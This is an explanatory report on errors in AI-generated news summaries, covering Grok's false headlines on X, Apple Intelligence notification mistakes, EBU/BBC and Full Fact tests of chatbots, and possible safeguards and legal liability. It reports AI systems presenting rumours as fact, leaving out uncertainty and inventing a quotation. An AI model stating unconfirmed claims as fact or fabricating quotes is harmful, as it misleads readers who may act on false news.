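Even an accurate automated summary can give a rumour more authority than it had in the original posts. A post on X shows which account wrote it, so readers can see that a report of missiles in Tel Aviv comes from a stranger. When Grok condenses such posts into a headline, it omits the account names, and X itself seems to be reporting the attack.

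In a BBC survey cited in the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Yet language models tend to leave out doubt. OpenAI researchers quoted by the EBU and BBC blame training and tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

Explore then shows the headline to people who never saw the posts. About 80% of X's users never post and log on only to see what is happening, according to Social Media Today. If no employee checks the text first, that task falls to readers. This matters more for a story about missiles than for one about a basketball player, because people may act on news of an attack within minutes, and Israelis were already expecting an attack in April 2024.

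The copied posts about Tel Aviv may have spread without any plan, but somebody could arrange similar copying to produce a false headline. In March 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had found a man in Pakistan running 31 accounts that posted AI-generated war videos. All 31 were hacked, and on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, their usernames had changed to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar. A system that counts accounts would treat this one man as 31 separate sources. Thirty-one is a small number compared with the tens of thousands of posts that Grok sometimes analysed for a summary, but that many accounts could produce a large share of the posts in the first minutes of a rumour. Nobody has shown that these videos influenced a Grok headline.

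Rewriting a headline, as X did with its false report of Jimmy Carter's death, does not reach people who have already closed the app or relatives they sent a screenshot to.

### What X pays for

X pays some users according to the views, likes and shares their posts attract. RTÉ reported that critics blamed these payments for encouraging fake war footage in 2026. The incentive would exist without Grok, but automated headlines could strengthen it, because a false post that helps start a trend may gain more views once Explore promotes the subject.

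On 3 March 2026 Bier announced that X would suspend users from its payment programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI. A second violation would lead to permanent removal from the programme. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) called the policy "notably narrow" because it covers only paid creators and only AI-generated videos of armed conflict. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI Generated War Footage* (2026) pointed out that suspended users can still post the videos but earn nothing from them.

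The rule would not have covered the Tel Aviv rumour, because that used real footage from Crimea with a false caption. Enforcement is also likely to be slow. X said it would find violations through Community Notes, metadata and other technical signals, according to The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026). Community Notes usually appear hours after a post has spread.

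### Apple's notification summaries

A company can avoid repeating many rumours by summarising published journalism instead of social media posts. Apple did this on the iPhone, where its AI system, Apple Intelligence, condensed several notifications from a news app into one.

In December 2024, within days of the feature's UK launch, an iPhone displayed a summary under the BBC's name that included "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom police had arrested over the murder of healthcare executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The same notification summarised two other stories correctly. BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* also described a 21 November notification that grouped three New York Times articles and included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The original article said that the International Criminal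 Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot of this notification.

Apple's software changed the meaning of accurate BBC journalism, whereas Grok apparently repeated false posts about Tel Aviv faithfully. Comparing each summary with its source could have caught Apple's mistakes. Those mistakes also damaged the publisher's reputation, since the false news appeared under its name. In the BBC's survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

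Apple declined to comment on the BBC's complaint, but about a month later it withdrew the feature for news. It told Silicon Republic (2025) that summaries for news and entertainment apps would be "temporarily unavailable" in the test version of its next software update, iOS 18.3, while it worked on improvements. Summaries for other apps continued but appeared in italics, and the settings page warned of possible errors, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025).

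Apple's news summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and reached the public that autumn. Users could switch them on or off by category, and each carried a label naming Apple Intelligence, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). The first time a user enabled them for news, the phone showed a warning in red. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* gives one person's impression that wrong summaries used to appear about once a week across all apps, with none recalled since the feature's return. Apple has said little about what it changed. In iOS 27, the current version, users choose which apps' notifications to summarise, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*.

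### Tests of AI assistants on news

The largest test of how AI handles published news, by the EBU and BBC, covered ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions to the free version of each assistant, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audiences, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

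"News Integrity in AI Assistants" found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. In some of these, the assistant gave no source or cited one that did not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

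Old information caused many of the errors. At the end of May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. The death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had kept changing, and nearly half the answers about it had a significant problem, even with sourcing problems excluded. Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, noted that the assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. A summary of a military crisis could easily go wrong in the same way, even if every source was accurate when it was written.

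The BBC had run its own smaller test on answers from December 2024. On BBC questions alone, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the next round. The two rounds differed somewhat in method and in the versions tested, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The judges were journalists rating how AI companies used journalism, often their own employer's, so they may have been strict.

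The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. It has probably not published another round, since it was still using the 2025 figures at an event in Geneva in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Over five months from February 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini about claims it was about to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer channels, which do not give the answers most users see, and Google added that the Gemini versions were out of date. A separate Full Fact project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the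 chatbots sometimes presented outdated facts as current.

Chatbots did better in a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The testers put 30 questions containing foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, and the chatbots challenged the false claims more often (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled in June. By the time of an August report, others had had weeks to correct that story. Full Fact asked its questions just before it published its own correction, which is closer to Grok's position on 4 April 2024.

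These error rates can't be used to estimate how often X's headlines were wrong. The assistants answered questions, often difficult ones, mainly from articles, while Grok chose what to report from posts, without being asked. The tests do show that systems given real journalism can still make many errors.

### Checks before publication

Human review is the oldest safeguard at X. Evan Hansen, a former Twitter executive, recalled that AI drafts still needed human checks, though his is a single account without figures for how many errors the checkers caught. He told The Wall Street Journal that AI could do the job but required careful handling. Katie Harbath, a former public-policy director at Facebook, told the newspaper that breaking news would always need humans to provide context while the facts were unknown. In a blog post of 14 December prompted by Apple's mistakes, the programmer Simon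 Willison (2024) called it irresponsible to let a language model condense headlines without human review.

An editor would probably have stopped the Tel Aviv headline because no news agency was reporting an attack. Having editors check headlines would require staff at all hours and in many languages, and would add some delay. X could reduce both by having people check only headlines about attacks, deaths and crimes by named individuals. Those categories would have covered the false stories about Tel Aviv, Kamala Harris, Carter and Klay Thompson. A story about a company's share price could still be published unchecked.

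X assigned staff to respond to at least one crisis. The day after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, Linda Yaccarino, then its chief executive, told employees that X was treating the shooting as a "major incident" and prioritizing action against posts that broke its rules. Grok got headlines about the shooting wrong that weekend.

One safeguard would be to require independent sources before a headline could state an event as fact. Software can recognise nearly identical sentences and repeated video, so it could have grouped most of the Tel Aviv posts into a handful of sources. This would work less well for a forgery that thousands of people discuss in their own words, like the doctored screenshot about Lowe's. Requiring coverage by two news outlets would screen out many forgeries, though both outlets might be repeating the same agency report.

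Such a rule works only if the system can decline to publish. NewsGuard found that chatbots stopped declining questions about the news once they could search the web. Their non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. According to the EBU and BBC, NewsGuard saw this change as a cause of the increase in false answers.

X could also hold back any report of an attack or a death until someone confirms it. This would have stopped the Tel Aviv headline even without improving Grok, and it needs fewer staff than reviewing everything.

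The objection to making headlines wait for two news agencies is that posts on X are sometimes both true and first. When Trump was shot, for example, some Threads users found Threads slower than X. People evidently turn to X in a war, as its usage reached a record on 1 March 2026, the day after the attack on Iran, and another on 2 March. If a missile is on its way, a delayed headline is no use as a warning.

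The strength of this objection depends on how often such rumours are true. If one in four were, publishing headlines immediately would produce three false alarms for every early warning. The early warning would also add little in Tel Aviv, where residents have sirens, and people could still read the underlying posts if X held back the headline. Delay does more harm in places without reporters or official alerts, where posts may be the only news of a massacre for hours. In those places, X would do better to publish a headline that makes clear who is making the claim than to publish nothing.

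### Wording, corrections and warnings

Naming the source in the headline, as in "Users claim that Iran has struck Tel Aviv", adds only a few words. The attribution has to be in the headline because few readers look for it elsewhere. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Grok's summary about Joe Biden's supposed medical emergency had the word "unconfirmed" in the text below the headline, where it did little good. Even with attribution, a prominent headline still spreads the claim, and a frightened reader may not notice the words "Users claim".

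Visible corrections are also easy to make. X could have kept a note on the Carter story saying that an earlier version was false, and sent a notice to accounts that had opened it. The main drawback is embarrassment. A correction can't help the first readers of a false alarm until it reaches them, and an automatic correction may need checking too. Grok had given Full Fact an invented quotation in which New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok withdrew the quotation but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor.

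X and Apple both chose disclaimers, which are probably the weakest safeguard. In two experiments published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related label on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was the same for true and false headlines, and only a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. So a general warning makes readers slightly more sceptical of all reports but does not help them identify false ones. X's notice may have had even less effect because it sat below the text.

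### Legal responsibility

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but it covers only information from "another information content provider", and Grok's headlines are X's own product. No known ruling settles how the law applies to them. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, so a disclaimer may protect a company better than it protects readers. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission fined X €120 million under the act in December 2025, partly because its paid check marks misled users about which accounts were authentic. In January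 2026 it began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform, mainly because of sexualised images rather than false news. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been separately investigating the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok since April 2025.
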